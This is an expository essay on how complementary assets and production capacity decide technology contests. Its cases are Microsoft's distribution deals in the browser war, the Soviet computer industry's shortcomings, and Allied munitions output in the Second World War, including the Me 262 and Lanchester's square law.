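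Some computer makers tried to remove Internet Explorer from their PCs. Compaq, which sold more copies of Windows than any other computer maker, began shipping PCs with a Navigator icon in place of the Internet Explorer icon. In May 1996 Microsoft threatened to cancel Compaq's Windows license. Compaq's executives did not think the company could last long without Windows, and they restored the Internet Explorer icon the next month. Microsoft also stopped computer makers from promoting other browsers the first time a new PC started up. Compaq later agreed to promote only Internet Explorer, and in return Microsoft guaranteed it the lowest price for Windows. IBM and Gateway kept offering Navigator and paid more for Windows. By January 1998, only four of the 60 product lines that Microsoft tracked at the major manufacturers included Navigator.

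AOL was the largest company selling internet access, with about five million subscribers in early 1996. Its chairman, Steve Case, wanted AOL's software included in Windows, with an icon on the desktop. Bill Gates refused at first because this would help AOL against Microsoft's own online service, MSN. His executives pointed out that computer makers were already putting AOL on the desktop, and he gave in. In March 1996 AOL agreed to build Internet Explorer into its software. The agreement allowed AOL to ship no more than 15 percent of its copies with another browser and barred it from telling subscribers that Navigator would work with AOL. Microsoft also paid AOL to move existing subscribers over. The share of subscribers whose AOL software included Internet Explorer rose from 34 percent in January 1997 to 92 percent a year later.

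AOL chose Microsoft partly for distribution and partly because it wanted a browser that it could build into its own program, so that subscribers would never notice another company's product. Microsoft had such a browser ready, while Netscape had only promised one, so Internet Explorer was arguably the better technology for AOL's purposes.

Microsoft made similar deals with other internet providers, most of them less strict. It also let providers distribute Internet Explorer for free, while Netscape charged them $15 to $20 a copy.

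### Separating quality from distribution

The national figures don't show whether Internet Explorer gained users because of Microsoft's deals or because the browser improved, since both happened at about the same time. Version 3 came out in August 1996, and AOL's subscribers began using it that November. Jackson pointed out that Internet Explorer's growth sped up months before version 4, the first version to win many head-to-head reviews. That is good evidence that Microsoft didn't win by having a better browser, but growth could also have sped up then because people started switching once Internet Explorer was no longer worse.

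Comparing internet providers is more useful because their customers all had access to the same browsers at the same time. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia used AdKnowledge's data to compare how Internet Explorer's share changed from January 1997 to August 1998. Among customers of providers that had accepted no restrictions from Microsoft, it rose from about 20 percent to about 30 percent. Among customers of AOL and its subsidiary CompuServe, it rose from 22 percent to 87 percent. Across all providers, it rose from 22 percent to 49 percent.

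If the unrestricted providers show what would have happened everywhere without the deals, then 10 of the 27 points came from a better browser, a price of zero and inclusion in Windows, and the other 17, nearly two-thirds of the increase, came from the deals with providers.

This estimate has at least two problems. AOL attracted beginners, who were more likely than most people to use whatever browser they were given. The unrestricted providers, meanwhile, mostly shipped other browsers. A Microsoft study found that Internet Explorer made up only 14 percent of the browsers shipped by providers that had not made it their default. The comparison shows that defaults had a large effect, but not which browser people would have chosen without a default.

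In November 1998, when AOL was about to buy Netscape, AOL's executives told their board that switching AOL to Navigator would move the browser market from about 50/50 to 65/35 in Netscape's favor. By that estimate, a single distribution deal accounted for about 15 points of market share.

The main statistical study is *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice* (2010, first released in 2005), by the Stanford economist Timothy Bresnahan and Pai-Ling Yin, who was then at Harvard Business School. They used data on the browsers people had in the late 1990s and separately analyzed how quickly people adopted new versions and which brand they chose. They measured technical progress by the release of newer versions, and distribution by the browsers that came with new PCs.

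Anyone can download a new version as soon as it comes out, so use should shift soon after each release if quality drives browser choice, but as people buy new computers if distribution does. Comparing versions of the same browser also removes the effect of the company's reputation, since someone who moves from Internet Explorer 2 to Internet Explorer 3 is a Microsoft user before and after.

Distribution had the larger effect in both analyses. In an interview excerpted in *Channels vs. Superior Product* (2006), Yin said distribution was twice as important as technical progress in the spread of new browsers. If the two effects simply add up, distribution accounts for two-thirds of the combined effect. That is close to the rough estimate from the court's figures, though partly by luck, because one estimate concerns new PCs and the other concerns internet providers. Her ratio also comes from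 a period when PC sales were booming. Had fewer people been buying computers, the browsers that came with them would have mattered less.

According to the Chicago Fed, Bresnahan told a conference that people were "rationally ignorant" about browsers and mostly used the one that came with their computer. Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin tested this idea in a later draft, *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice* (2011). People might keep a default because switching is a nuisance, the alternatives are about equally good, or they don't know what the alternatives offer. The researchers checked survey answers against the browser each person had and treated mistakes as a sign of poor information. They concluded that lack of information mattered far more than the other two reasons.

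In their model, people first either find out about new products or don't, and only those who find out can decide to switch. In any month, then,

share who switch = share who find out × share of those who think it worth switching

If 10 percent of users find out about a new browser in a given month and half of them think it worth the trouble, 5 percent switch. An excellent browser might persuade everyone who finds out about it, but that is still only 10 percent. A default also reaches the other 90 percent, once they buy a new computer. (The percentages are made up, but they show why a better product may spread slowly.)

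### The case for quality

Stan Liebowitz of the University of Texas at Dallas and Stephen Margolis of North Carolina State University have long doubted that markets get stuck with inferior products. In *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*, they apply that view to the antitrust suit against Microsoft. A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable as more people use it, as a telephone does. Many economists think such products can keep their lead after something better comes along. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the better product usually takes over anyway.

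The book *Winners, Losers and Microsoft* compares market shares with computer magazine reviews for several kinds of software. According to a favorable review by FEE, a free-market foundation, differences in quality can also explain Internet Explorer's gains. Many of Microsoft's other programs succeeded first on Apple's Macintosh, where owning Windows didn't help. That is a good argument that quality explains those programs' success, but it doesn't apply to browsers, because Microsoft worked hard to get Apple to install Internet Explorer on the Macintosh as well.

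The national figures fit their view quite well. Reviewers preferred Navigator when it had 80 percent of the market, and their preferences were evenly split by the time the two browsers had equal market shares. The switch by large companies also supports their view. A company that sets an official browser policy has presumably looked at the alternatives, so ignorance is unlikely to explain its choice, though price and compatibility with Windows may have influenced it.

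Browser quality does not easily explain why Internet Explorer did so much better at AOL and CompuServe than at the unrestricted providers. AOL chose Microsoft because it wanted a browser it could build into its software, but that does not explain why so many of its subscribers used Internet Explorer.

Microsoft disputed some of the facts. Microsoft (1999) argued that the government had to prove that Microsoft had shut Netscape out of distribution, and that its contracts had never forbidden computer makers to install Navigator. Its economist, Richard Schmalensee, cited a survey showing that Navigator's share held steady at about 55 percent for much of 1997, while Internet Explorer took users from smaller browsers. AdKnowledge's data showed Navigator's share falling from 75 percent to 56 percent over the same months. Jackson gave Schmalensee's survey no weight, because many respondents had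 misunderstood the questions and Microsoft's own executives did not believe its figures for 1996.

Jackson agreed with Liebowitz and Margolis that quality mattered, and thought Internet Explorer would probably not have gained so much if Microsoft had not made it about as good as Navigator. But quality depended partly on Microsoft's other assets. Windows revenue paid for the thousand developers, while Netscape got much of its income from selling a product that Microsoft gave away. If Navigator fell behind later because Netscape was short of money, then market share would follow quality as Liebowitz and Margolis say, but Microsoft's capital would be the underlying cause of both. The data can show that defaults moved a large part of the market once the browsers were about equal, but not who would have won in the end if Microsoft had offered a good free browser with Windows and made no other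 deals.

In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld in part the ruling that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The judges reversed the ruling that it had illegally tried to monopolize browsers, and they told a lower court to reconsider whether tying Internet Explorer to Windows was illegal. They also threw out an order to split the company in two. They took the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, off the case because he had given secret interviews to reporters, though they found no evidence that he was actually biased.

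### What Microsoft won

AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998 for $4.3 billion in stock. It then owned a good browser and had the right to drop the exclusive terms of its deal with Microsoft at the end of the year, but it kept them because its place in Windows had brought in about 970,000 new subscribers in a year, 11 percent of the total. Microsoft had also achieved its main aim, since developers no longer expected Navigator to replace Windows as the platform they wrote programs for.

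Gates said in 1996 that he could use the space on the Windows desktop to win the browser contest, sell it to the highest bidder, or promote Microsoft's own services. He chose the browser and accepted that MSN would lose much of its advantage. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson describe a related problem inside the company. Microsoft's new internet business did well while independent, but it came into conflict with the older business over assets that both needed. The older business eventually took control and "effectively crippled" the new one. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson found the same pattern at IBM, whose PC business had also started well.

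Companies other than Microsoft built the largest new internet businesses, including Google in search. Winning the browser market gave Microsoft little power over the companies whose sites people visited, because Internet Explorer could open Google's website as easily as Navigator could. *The rise of Chrome* describes how Internet Explorer eventually lost its lead to a browser made by Google.

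## Soviet computers, 1950 to 1990

The Soviet Union was one of the first countries to build electronic computers, and in the mid-1950s only one Western machine was clearly better than its best. Fifteen years later, the United States was making 20 computers for every one made in the Soviet Union, and Soviet offices and factories got little use out of the computers they had. EMI and Netscape had lost to competitors that owned the complementary assets they lacked. In the Soviet Union, hardly anyone had the complementary assets that computer designers needed, and Western governments tried to stop the designers from buying them abroad.

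### How close the machines were

Sergei Lebedev, an engineer in Kiev, led the team that built the first Soviet computer, the MESM. According to Galaxus' *Sergey Lebedev and the first Soviet computer*, about 20 people worked on it and it was fully operational by 1951. It performed about 50 operations a second, while the American ENIAC of 1946 could do 5,000 additions a second. According to Monoskop's *Computing and cybernetics in CEE*, three Soviet computers and ten American ones were running in 1952.

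Lebedev's next machine, the BESM, was far better. He described it in October 1955 at a conference in Darmstadt, West Germany, attended by Alston Householder of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Householder reported in Computers and Automation (1955) that the BESM had averaged 7,000 to 8,000 operations a second on an important problem. He thought it compared favorably in speed and capacity with every American or European computer except IBM's NORC, which could do about 15,000. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *General Purpose Electronic Digital Computer BESM-1* gives the BESM a slightly higher speed, 8,000 to 10,000. Householder was relying on Lebedev's account, but American newspapers took the news seriously. *What Did the Americans Know?*, a survey of American reporting on Soviet computers, cites a front-page New York Times headline from that December, "Soviet Electronic Brain Equals Best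 in U.S., Americans Find."

The BESM-6 followed in the second half of the 1960s. It could carry out up to a million instructions a second with only about 60,000 transistors, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. The Science Museum Group's *BESM-6 Supercomputer* describes it as the last Soviet machine to match a Western one, the CDC 6600. That comparison is generous, since the CDC 6600 came out in 1964 and could do up to about 3 million operations a second. The best Soviet and American machines were close in the mid-1950s, but the gap had widened a decade later.

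### What Soviet computer makers lacked

*Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), a secret CIA memorandum, gives the most detailed production figures. It estimates that the Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970 and the United States about 16,000, and that the totals for 1955 to 1969 were about 5,200 and 90,000. The United States therefore made about 20 times as many computers in 1970, though its economy was nowhere near 20 times as large. The CIA pieced the Soviet numbers together from scattered reports and known installations, with a great deal of interpolation, so the true figures could be quite different. But even if the Soviet Union made twice as many computers in 1970 as estimated, the United States still made about ten times as many.

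The analysts called the logical design of Soviet computers "rather good", though at least a generation behind by then. They thought the worst problems were in mass production and "mass utilization", their term for training, installation, maintenance and software.

Integrated circuits, which combine several transistors on one chip, were the most important missing component. By 1971 most modern American computers had them, but every Soviet computer in production still used separate transistors because Soviet electronics factories could not make enough of the new circuits. Assembly was also backward, with workers building most computers by hand in batches of about 20. Two machines of the same model sometimes differed so much in their circuitry that they could not run the same programs.

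Tape drives, printers and card readers were even worse and caused most of the breakdowns. They need precise mechanical parts, and the Soviet Union had neglected the office-machine industry that would have had the skills to make them. Anne Fitzpatrick, who edited the English version of Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010), also traces the Soviet computer industry's lag partly to the lack of a large punched-card business. IBM, by contrast, had made card machines for decades before it made a computer.

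The BESM-6 could not run at full capacity because it had too little memory, no magnetic disks, poor tape drives and slow printers. Its problem was speed, but unreliable equipment can also limit the use of a good processor. If a job needs a processor, a memory, a tape drive, a card reader and a printer all at once, and each works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole system works 0.9⁵ of the time, or 59 percent. A perfect processor would raise that only to 66 percent.

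Customers got little help once they had a computer. Many had to install it themselves, with manuals that were superficial and full of errors. When it broke, they improvised repairs, which could change the circuitry enough that programs written for that model no longer ran on it. Factories supplied few basic programs and did nothing to help users exchange their own. Some computers sat idle for months because nobody at the site could program them.

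The number of different models made the software shortage worse. The CIA listed about 40, and total production through 1970 was about 6,000, so the average model had about 150 machines. A program written for one model therefore had few potential users, and some of them had rewired their machines, which could stop it from working. Windows, by contrast, attracted programmers because most PCs ran it.

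Many of these missing items would have been generic assets for a Western company. EMI bought most of its scanner's parts from outside suppliers, while Soviet computer plants had to make even common hardware themselves. Whether an asset is generic depends on the country, because a company can rent or buy only what nearby suppliers sell.

### How factory targets produced the gaps

Soviet planners rewarded factories for meeting production targets and gave them little reason to look after customers. Suppose a plant has a target of 100 computers and has finished 90 by December. Ten more count toward the target even if they are full of defects. Repairing last year's computers doesn't count, and it takes engineers away from the last ten. The CIA's analysts believed that managers relaxed their quality standards to reach planned output.

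A Soviet computer plant had done its job once it shipped a machine, so it had little incentive to keep the machine working. Xerox had the opposite incentive because it leased its copiers and earned nothing from a broken one.

Design was similarly separated from production. A research institute designed a computer, a government committee accepted it, and a plant that had played little part in the design then had to build it. The designers gave too little thought to whether the plant could make the machine in quantity, and the institute and the plant did not cooperate regularly while production was starting up. New models kept appearing, although, as the analysts pointed out, central planning should have made it easy to settle on a few standard ones.

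### The decision to copy IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of small and large computers that could all run the same programs. It was a great commercial success. The Soviet government decided to build its own compatible family, called the Unified System or Ryad. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes it as effectively a reverse engineering of the IBM machines.

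Accounts differ on when the Soviet Union made the decision. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior Soviet scientific official had leaked it about ten years earlier. The official history dates it to December 1969, when several Eastern European countries joined the project. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, a history thesis on export controls, treats a 1967 government resolution as the turning point.

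The main attraction was software. IBM's customers had the world's largest collection of programs, and the planners hoped to use it instead of writing their own. A single family of computers would also replace the jumble of incompatible models. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) gives even more weight to the planners' caution, since IBM had already proved that the design worked and that factories could mass-produce it.

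In 1971 a senior planning official hinted that 12,000 to 15,000 Ryad computers would be available during the 1971–1975 five-year plan. The Soviet Union and its allies made about 1,700, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). Quantity production of the first models began in late 1972, almost three years late, and the largest models were still in development in 1975. The machines produced fell well short of their specifications.

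| Model | Main producer | Planned speed (thousand operations a second) | Actual speed | Planned memory (thousand characters) | Actual memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | Soviet Union | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030 | Soviet Union | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 | East Germany | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

Shortages of parts and outdated production methods held back Soviet computer making. Integrated circuits were scarce until 1973, and the armed forces had first pick of the good ones. Workers still wired the machines by hand and tested them with voltmeters, while most Western producers used computerized equipment. Soviet factories could not make large disk drives, so most Ryad computers used small Bulgarian drives or Western imports.

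Many IBM programs needed more memory and disk space than a Ryad had, which also spoiled the plan to borrow software. Soviet engineers had built the machines from different circuits, so they had to rewrite the lowest level of IBM's software, the instructions that control the hardware directly. Western experts judged that adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them. Young programmers found the work tedious, and some computer operators needed an English dictionary to understand the system's messages. The Soviet Union eventually got much of the software working, but it was slow to provide the documentation and support that made IBM's programs useful to customers.

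East Germany did much better with the same plan. Its ES-1040 was reliable and ran an unmodified IBM operating system. East German engineers had more experience with high-quality manufacturing and worked closely with West German companies. They put at least 7,000 person-years into copying the IBM machine. East Germany also had a planned economy, so planning alone can't explain why the Soviet copies were so poor. But by the end of 1975, East Germany was making only about 100 ES-1040s a year, each with a quarter of the intended memory.

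### Whether copying was the mistake

Some people who worked in Soviet computing blamed the decision to copy Western machines. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one." Cappiello argues that the government abandoned much original work by some of its best scientists and made itself dependent on its main adversary for new ideas. The early Soviet designs were original, and Fitzpatrick considers many of them more efficient at calculation than their Western counterparts. A country that copies a machine also starts several years behind, and by the time it catches up, there is a newer machine to copy. The CIA put the lag in general-purpose computers at about seven years in the mid-1970s, and expected that in the late 1980s the Soviet Union would be using equivalents of Western computers from the early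 1970s.

A native design would probably have had the same problems that held back the copies. The BESM-6 was the best of the native line, and it too lacked disks, memory and decent tape drives. The older machines were built for scientists and handled business records poorly. Cappiello herself accepts that foreign computers were already far superior by 1967. The native line also survived. Soviet factories had built only 32 BESM-6s by the end of 1970, but they kept making them into the 1980s and built more than 350 in all. Ryads made up about 17 percent of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975, though much of the rest was specialized equipment for the military and industry.

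The stronger criticism is that the Soviet Union copied the wrong part of IBM. Soviet engineers were already good at logical design, but IBM's success also depended on its factories, its repair staff and the people who taught customers what to do with a computer, which the Soviet Union could not get by copying a design. The CIA similarly warned in 1971 that the copy might ease the design problems but that "the production technology is still missing".

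That warning is useful evidence because it came early. The CIA's analysts named the missing assets before the first Ryads went into mass production, and predicted that the Soviet Union would not soon match IBM's production rates unless it could buy manufacturing technology from the West. They turned out to be right. (They had some help, since the program was already late when they wrote.)

### Western export controls

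The Soviet Union tried to buy that technology, but the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist countries, coordinating through a committee called COCOM. In 1971 the restrictions were still keeping the Soviet Union from getting the equipment to mass-produce integrated circuits and precise circuit boards. Teece thought an outsider rarely has complete control of an asset without a government's help, and in this case several governments were helping.

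Western controls on technology exports were far from complete. By 1977 the Soviet Union had acquired entire plants for making circuit boards and machinery for most of the steps in making integrated circuits, partly by legal purchase and partly by smuggling. It had also secretly obtained some IBM 360s to study. The CIA thought that Soviet progress in computing would have been even less impressive without Western equipment and technology, which suggests that tighter controls would have slowed it further.

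Cappiello argues that loosening the controls also did damage, because the prospect of buying from the West made Soviet research look like an unnecessary expense, and the remaining controls then kept the best technology out of reach. The timing fits, since the Soviet resolution of 1967 came within months of an American decision to let Eastern Europe license production lines for simple computers. But if Holland's source was right, the Soviet government had chosen to follow IBM about three years before the Americans relaxed the controls.

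Export controls help explain the shortage of chips and disk drives, but not the bad manuals or the factories that refused to repair the machines they had made. Western governments also did not prevent the Soviet Union from training more programmers.

### Innovation capacity and diffusion capacity

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses the Soviet Union as one of two historical cases in a theory about national power. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) contrasts diffusion capacity, the ability to spread innovations through an economy, with innovation capacity, the ability to produce new-to-the-world breakthroughs. Ding argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) that people who judge rising powers only by their innovations will misjudge those whose two capacities differ widely.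 He is mainly concerned that they overrate China.

His other historical case, the United States in the late 19th century, was the reverse of the Soviet Union. Germany had the top scientists and an excellent chemical industry, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories and at using basic chemical processes in many industries. It became the leading economy. In a book, Ding explains this through general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in most parts of an economy. Adapting them to each use takes large numbers of ordinary engineers, so a broad system of technical training matters more than a few outstanding laboratories.

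Some capable observers misjudged the Soviet Union in the way Ding describes. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an assistant to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to computerized control would bring "a tremendous advantage" and perhaps a radically new production technology by 1970. Instead, according to *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015), each industrial ministry built its own system, incompatible with the others, because the ministries did not want to share information or power. Gerovitch also reports that the economy produced about 4 billion documents a year in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, and that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to make an ordinary flat iron.

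Ding's theory defines success differently from Teece's. Teece asked who profits from an invention. In Ding's theory, a country with high diffusion capacity can succeed by using other people's inventions to grow, as the United States did, even if foreigners earn some of the profits. Some of the same assets matter in both theories, including trained users.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains several objections to Ding's book. Daniel Drezner doubts that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, which would make the theory better at explaining the past than at guiding policy. He also complains that it leaves out politics. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which training systems work before looking at which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that he has not done so, but replies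 that training systems take different forms in different periods, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, and all serve to widen the pool of engineers.

Wei and Solingen's objection is weaker for Soviet computers, because the CIA reported the shortage of programmers and technicians at the time. But the politics Drezner misses mattered a great deal in the Soviet case. Ministries kept their systems apart to protect their own power, and more engineers would not have changed that.

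### Other explanations, and the military exception

By 1971 the Soviet Union was behind in design as well as production, so its worst production figures don't show what happens when countries have equal technology. But the lack of complementary assets caused some of the design lag. The CIA noted that engineers could hardly test a new processor when the equipment connected to it kept breaking down, and they could not base designs on integrated circuits the country could not make.

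Soviet leaders also wanted fewer computers than Americans did, at least at first. In the 1950s they gave the industry only enough resources for science and engineering, and they didn't see the value of computers for keeping records until the early 1960s. Half of the about 1,200 Soviet computer installations that the CIA knew of in 1970 were in scientific institutes. Some of the early gap therefore reflects a choice, but that choice can't explain why the industry failed to meet the far more ambitious targets of the 1970s.

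Better computers might not have helped the civilian economy much. The CIA found that a Soviet computer ran 11 to 12 hours a day, while Western users thought a computer had to run 16 to 18 hours to justify its cost. It also took two and a half to three times as many people to operate as a computer in the West. A manager with a production target and a guaranteed customer had little to gain from information about costs, even if a computer could supply it quickly.

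Soviet military computing did better than civilian computing. In the early 1950s, the government secretly funded computers while Soviet newspapers mocked American "thinking machines." Its factories made seven copies of the Strela, a rival to the BESM, and scientists used them to help design the hydrogen bomb and missile defenses. (The country had tested an atomic bomb before it had a working computer.) The weapons work on the Strela needed only a few fast machines, and the mathematicians who used them could write their own programs. Military engineers also built special-purpose computers for tasks such as guiding missiles, and these had priority over civilian ones.

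Commanding forces and managing supplies required the same kind of computer that civilian offices needed, one with good disks, software and maintenance. The CIA did not expect Ryad computers to handle that work before the 1980s.

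## Weapons production in the Second World War

Mark Harrison, an economist at the University of Warwick, argues in *The economics of World War II* (1998) that the great powers kept catching up with one another's weapons and that Germany made most weapons better than America did, but that the Allies eventually won the war by making far more of them. Between 1942 and 1944, for example, Soviet factories made more than twice as many tanks as Germany did.

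### Quality and quantity

Harrison describes the improvement of weapons as a global process in which each country responded to what it met on the battlefield. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its troops ran into tanks better than their own, and German designers hurried to respond. By 1943 the new German tanks were better than the existing Soviet ones, so Soviet designers had to catch up. Fighter planes and radar developed in much the same way.

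A country did not have to be rich to design good weapons. The Soviet Union was poor by European standards but had an excellent arms industry, and Italy and Japan built fine ships and aircraft in small numbers. Britain and the United States failed to make good tanks and relied on fast-moving infantry with strong air support.

Harrison's figures for fighter speeds don't show a German lead, although he thinks that probably only Germany made high-quality weapons of every kind. The American P-51B Mustang could reach 700 kilometers an hour and the British Spitfire IX 657, compared with 630 for the German Messerschmitt 109G and 625 for the Focke-Wulf 190. Speed is only one measure of a fighter, but on this evidence the two sides were nearly equal in technology, each ahead in some weapons for a year or two.

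The warring countries were much further apart in the quantity of weapons they produced. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, uses estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, a former senior economist at the U.S. War Production Board. The estimates give each country's annual munitions production in billions of dollars, at 1944 American prices.

| Year | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Germany | Japan |
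|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–39 (average) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 1940 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1941 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1942 | 20 | 9 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 1943 | 38 | 11 | 14 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 1944 | 42 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 6 |

From 1942 to 1944 the three Allies in the table produced more than three times as much as Germany and Japan. Harrison's counts of individual weapons for the same years, in thousands, show a similar gap.

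| Country | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Guns | Combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 86.0 | 512 | 153.1 |
| Britain | 20.7 | 317 | 61.6 |
| Soviet Union | 77.5 | 380 | 84.8 |
| Germany | 35.2 | 262 | 65.0 |
| Japan | 2.4 | 126 | 40.7 |
| Italy | 2.0 | 7 | 8.9 |

The Allies made 4.7 times as many tanks as their enemies, 3.1 times as many guns and 2.6 times as many combat aircraft. The American figure for guns is slightly inflated, since about half were small weapons for ships and planes. German and Soviet output was much closer. Over the three years the Soviet Union made about $41.5 billion worth of munitions and Germany $39 billion, though Germany also had to fight Britain and the United States.

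### What made volume possible

The Allies started with larger economies. In 1938 the combined GDP of the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union was 2.4 times that of Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan. The ratio fell to 2.0 in 1941, after Germany conquered France, and rose to 3.1 in 1944, when American GDP was nearly twice its 1938 level. Harrison (2004) concludes in *Why the Rich Won* that the best way to prepare for a world war was to be large and prosperous beforehand, and that a country's war plans made little difference to how much it could supply.

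Economic size does not explain the Soviet Union's output, however. After the German invasion, its GDP fell to about 70 percent of Germany's in 1942, yet it made 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns that year, while Germany made 6,200. It had spent the 1930s building specialized arms factories and preparing civilian ones to switch to weapons. The government also moved threatened factories out of the invaders' reach and used rationing and force to keep them supplied with food and materials.

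The Allies also benefited from standard designs. They made a limited range of weapons from interchangeable parts on assembly lines, using workers who needed little skill and had no authority to change anything. German industry relied more on small firms and craftsmen who kept improving the product, which raised costs and left factories underused. Germany began switching to mass production in 1942 and 1943, and its output of tanks and self-propelled guns nearly tripled between 1942 and 1944. The Soviet Union had begun moving toward mass production before the war. It rewarded factories for volume, which suited an army that wanted huge numbers of a few designs, though the same practice later did a lot of harm to computer users.

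All six great powers that Harrison studied finished the war with more machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal, than they had at the start. The Allied advantage came instead from specialized equipment that made one design in long runs. An ordinary lathe is close to what Teece called a generic asset, while a production line built for one tank is cospecialized with that tank.

Factories also needed materials. The Allied navies confined Germany and Italy to overland trade with their neighbors and cut Japan off from much of what it imported. Japan raised military spending from 43 percent of national income in 1943 to 76 percent in 1944, and then its economy collapsed. Britain was no more self-sufficient in food and fuel, but it could import them by sea from the rest of the world.

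The Allies also shared supplies. In 1943 Soviet military spending equaled 76 percent of national income, by Harrison's estimate, but the Soviet economy itself had to provide only 58 percent. Net imports, mainly American aid, could have covered the other 18 percentage points. Britain got about 10 points from abroad in the same way. Germany got about 16, but mostly by taking resources from countries it had conquered. Its allies ran largely separate war economies and had little to share.

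### The Messerschmitt 262

The German Me 262 was the first jet fighter to go into service in large numbers. It was faster than any Allied fighter and carried four powerful cannon for shooting down bombers. Price's *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, an article for a Royal Air Force journal, reports that the German air force had accepted more than 1,200 by the end of April 1945. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the total built at nearly 1,500 and the number that saw combat at about 300.

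Even these figures overstate how many jets were in the air at once. The jets' best day was March 31, 1945, when they flew 58 fighter sorties, shot down 16 aircraft and lost four of their own. The 16 aircraft were less than 1 percent of the Allied planes over Germany that day.

Price blames the engine, the Junkers Jumo 004, more than anything else. The hottest parts of a jet engine need steel rich in nickel and chromium, and the Allied blockade had left Germany short of both. The turbine blades slowly stretched, and the combustion chambers, made of ordinary steel coated with aluminum, buckled. Early engines rarely ran more than ten hours before mechanics had to replace them. In June 1944 the engine's nominal life reached 25 hours, and Junkers froze the design so mass production could start. By September more than a hundred finished airframes had no engines.

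Britain made better jet engines than Germany, but far fewer of them. Its Welland engine ran for 150 hours between overhauls, according to Russell's review of the historian Hermione Giffard's book *Making Jet Engines in World War II*. Professional Engineering's *Thesis on the development of the jet engine* puts British production at 745 engines by 1945, a ninth of what Junkers and BMW produced, and American production at 296.

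Germany built nine times as many jet engines as Britain, but about a third of them never entered service because they were so badly made. If the rest lasted 25 hours and every British engine lasted 150, each usable German engine ran for a sixth as long. Since 9 × 2/3 × 1/6 = 1, the two countries got the same number of engine hours before the first overhaul. The exact match is a coincidence, and not every engine was a Welland or a Jumo 004, but this rough calculation suggests that Germany's lead in jet engines gave it little practical advantage.

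Giffard argues that Germany made jet engines largely to replace more expensive piston engines. The Jumo 004, the jet engine used in the Me 262, took about 700 hours of work to build, compared with typically 3,000 for a piston engine. Britain and the United States had better piston engines and the resources to build them, so they could develop jets more slowly. On this view, the Me 262 was partly a product of Germany's shortages, which makes it a poor example of a country choosing quality over quantity.

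The jets also needed pilots. By January 10, 1945, Germany had taken delivery of more than 500 Me 262s, but only about 60 were with operational units, and none of those was a day fighter. Three day-fighter groups were still in training, which stopped whenever the weather was bad or American bombers came over in force. Walther Hagenah, an experienced pilot who converted to the jet that winter, got one afternoon of classroom instruction and was not allowed to look at the engine because it was secret. Some others in his unit had only about a hundred hours of flying time, and he thought it was almost a crime to send them into combat.

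Hagenah's unit sometimes ran short of jet fuel, spare parts and engines. He believed that Germany was making enough, but that the transport system had become too chaotic to deliver them. By April, much of the rest of the fighter force had no fuel to fly. Allied pilots had learned to wait near the jets' airfields and attack as they took off or landed, when they were slow. On April 10 Germany sent up 55 jets against more than 2,000 American bombers and escorts and lost 27.

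Price calculates that Hitler's May 1944 order to use the Me 262 as a bomber delayed the first fighter unit by less than three weeks, because the engine was not ready for mass production anyway. The dates support this, although Hitler's insistence on bombing remains a popular explanation for the aircraft's failure. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Me 262* reports that he put bombing ahead of the fighter role over objections, but it also lists shortages of engines and alloys among the major causes of delay. It is harder to say how much better the engine would have been with enough nickel and chromium, since jet engines were new and the Jumo 004 had other faults.

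### Lanchester's square law

A simple model gives an idea of how much better a smaller force's weapons have to be. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, devised it around the time of the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains the version for aimed fire, in which everyone on each side can shoot at anyone on the other. Suppose one side has *R* units, each of which destroys *r* enemy units a day, and the other has *G* units, each of which destroys *g*. Then the two sides shrink at these rates:

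d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays the same throughout the battle. The side with the larger value of quality times the square of its numbers therefore wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also has more units for the enemy to destroy. A side outnumbered three to one needs weapons nine times as good to be equal.

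Suppose 200 ordinary tanks meet 100 that are each three times as effective. The larger force has a strength of 200² = 40,000 and the smaller one 3 × 100² = 30,000, so the larger force wins with 100 tanks left. But if the smaller force can fight the 200 as two separate groups of 100, it beats the first group with about 82 tanks left and the second with about 58. Germany did something similar on a larger scale when it defeated Poland and France before the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war.

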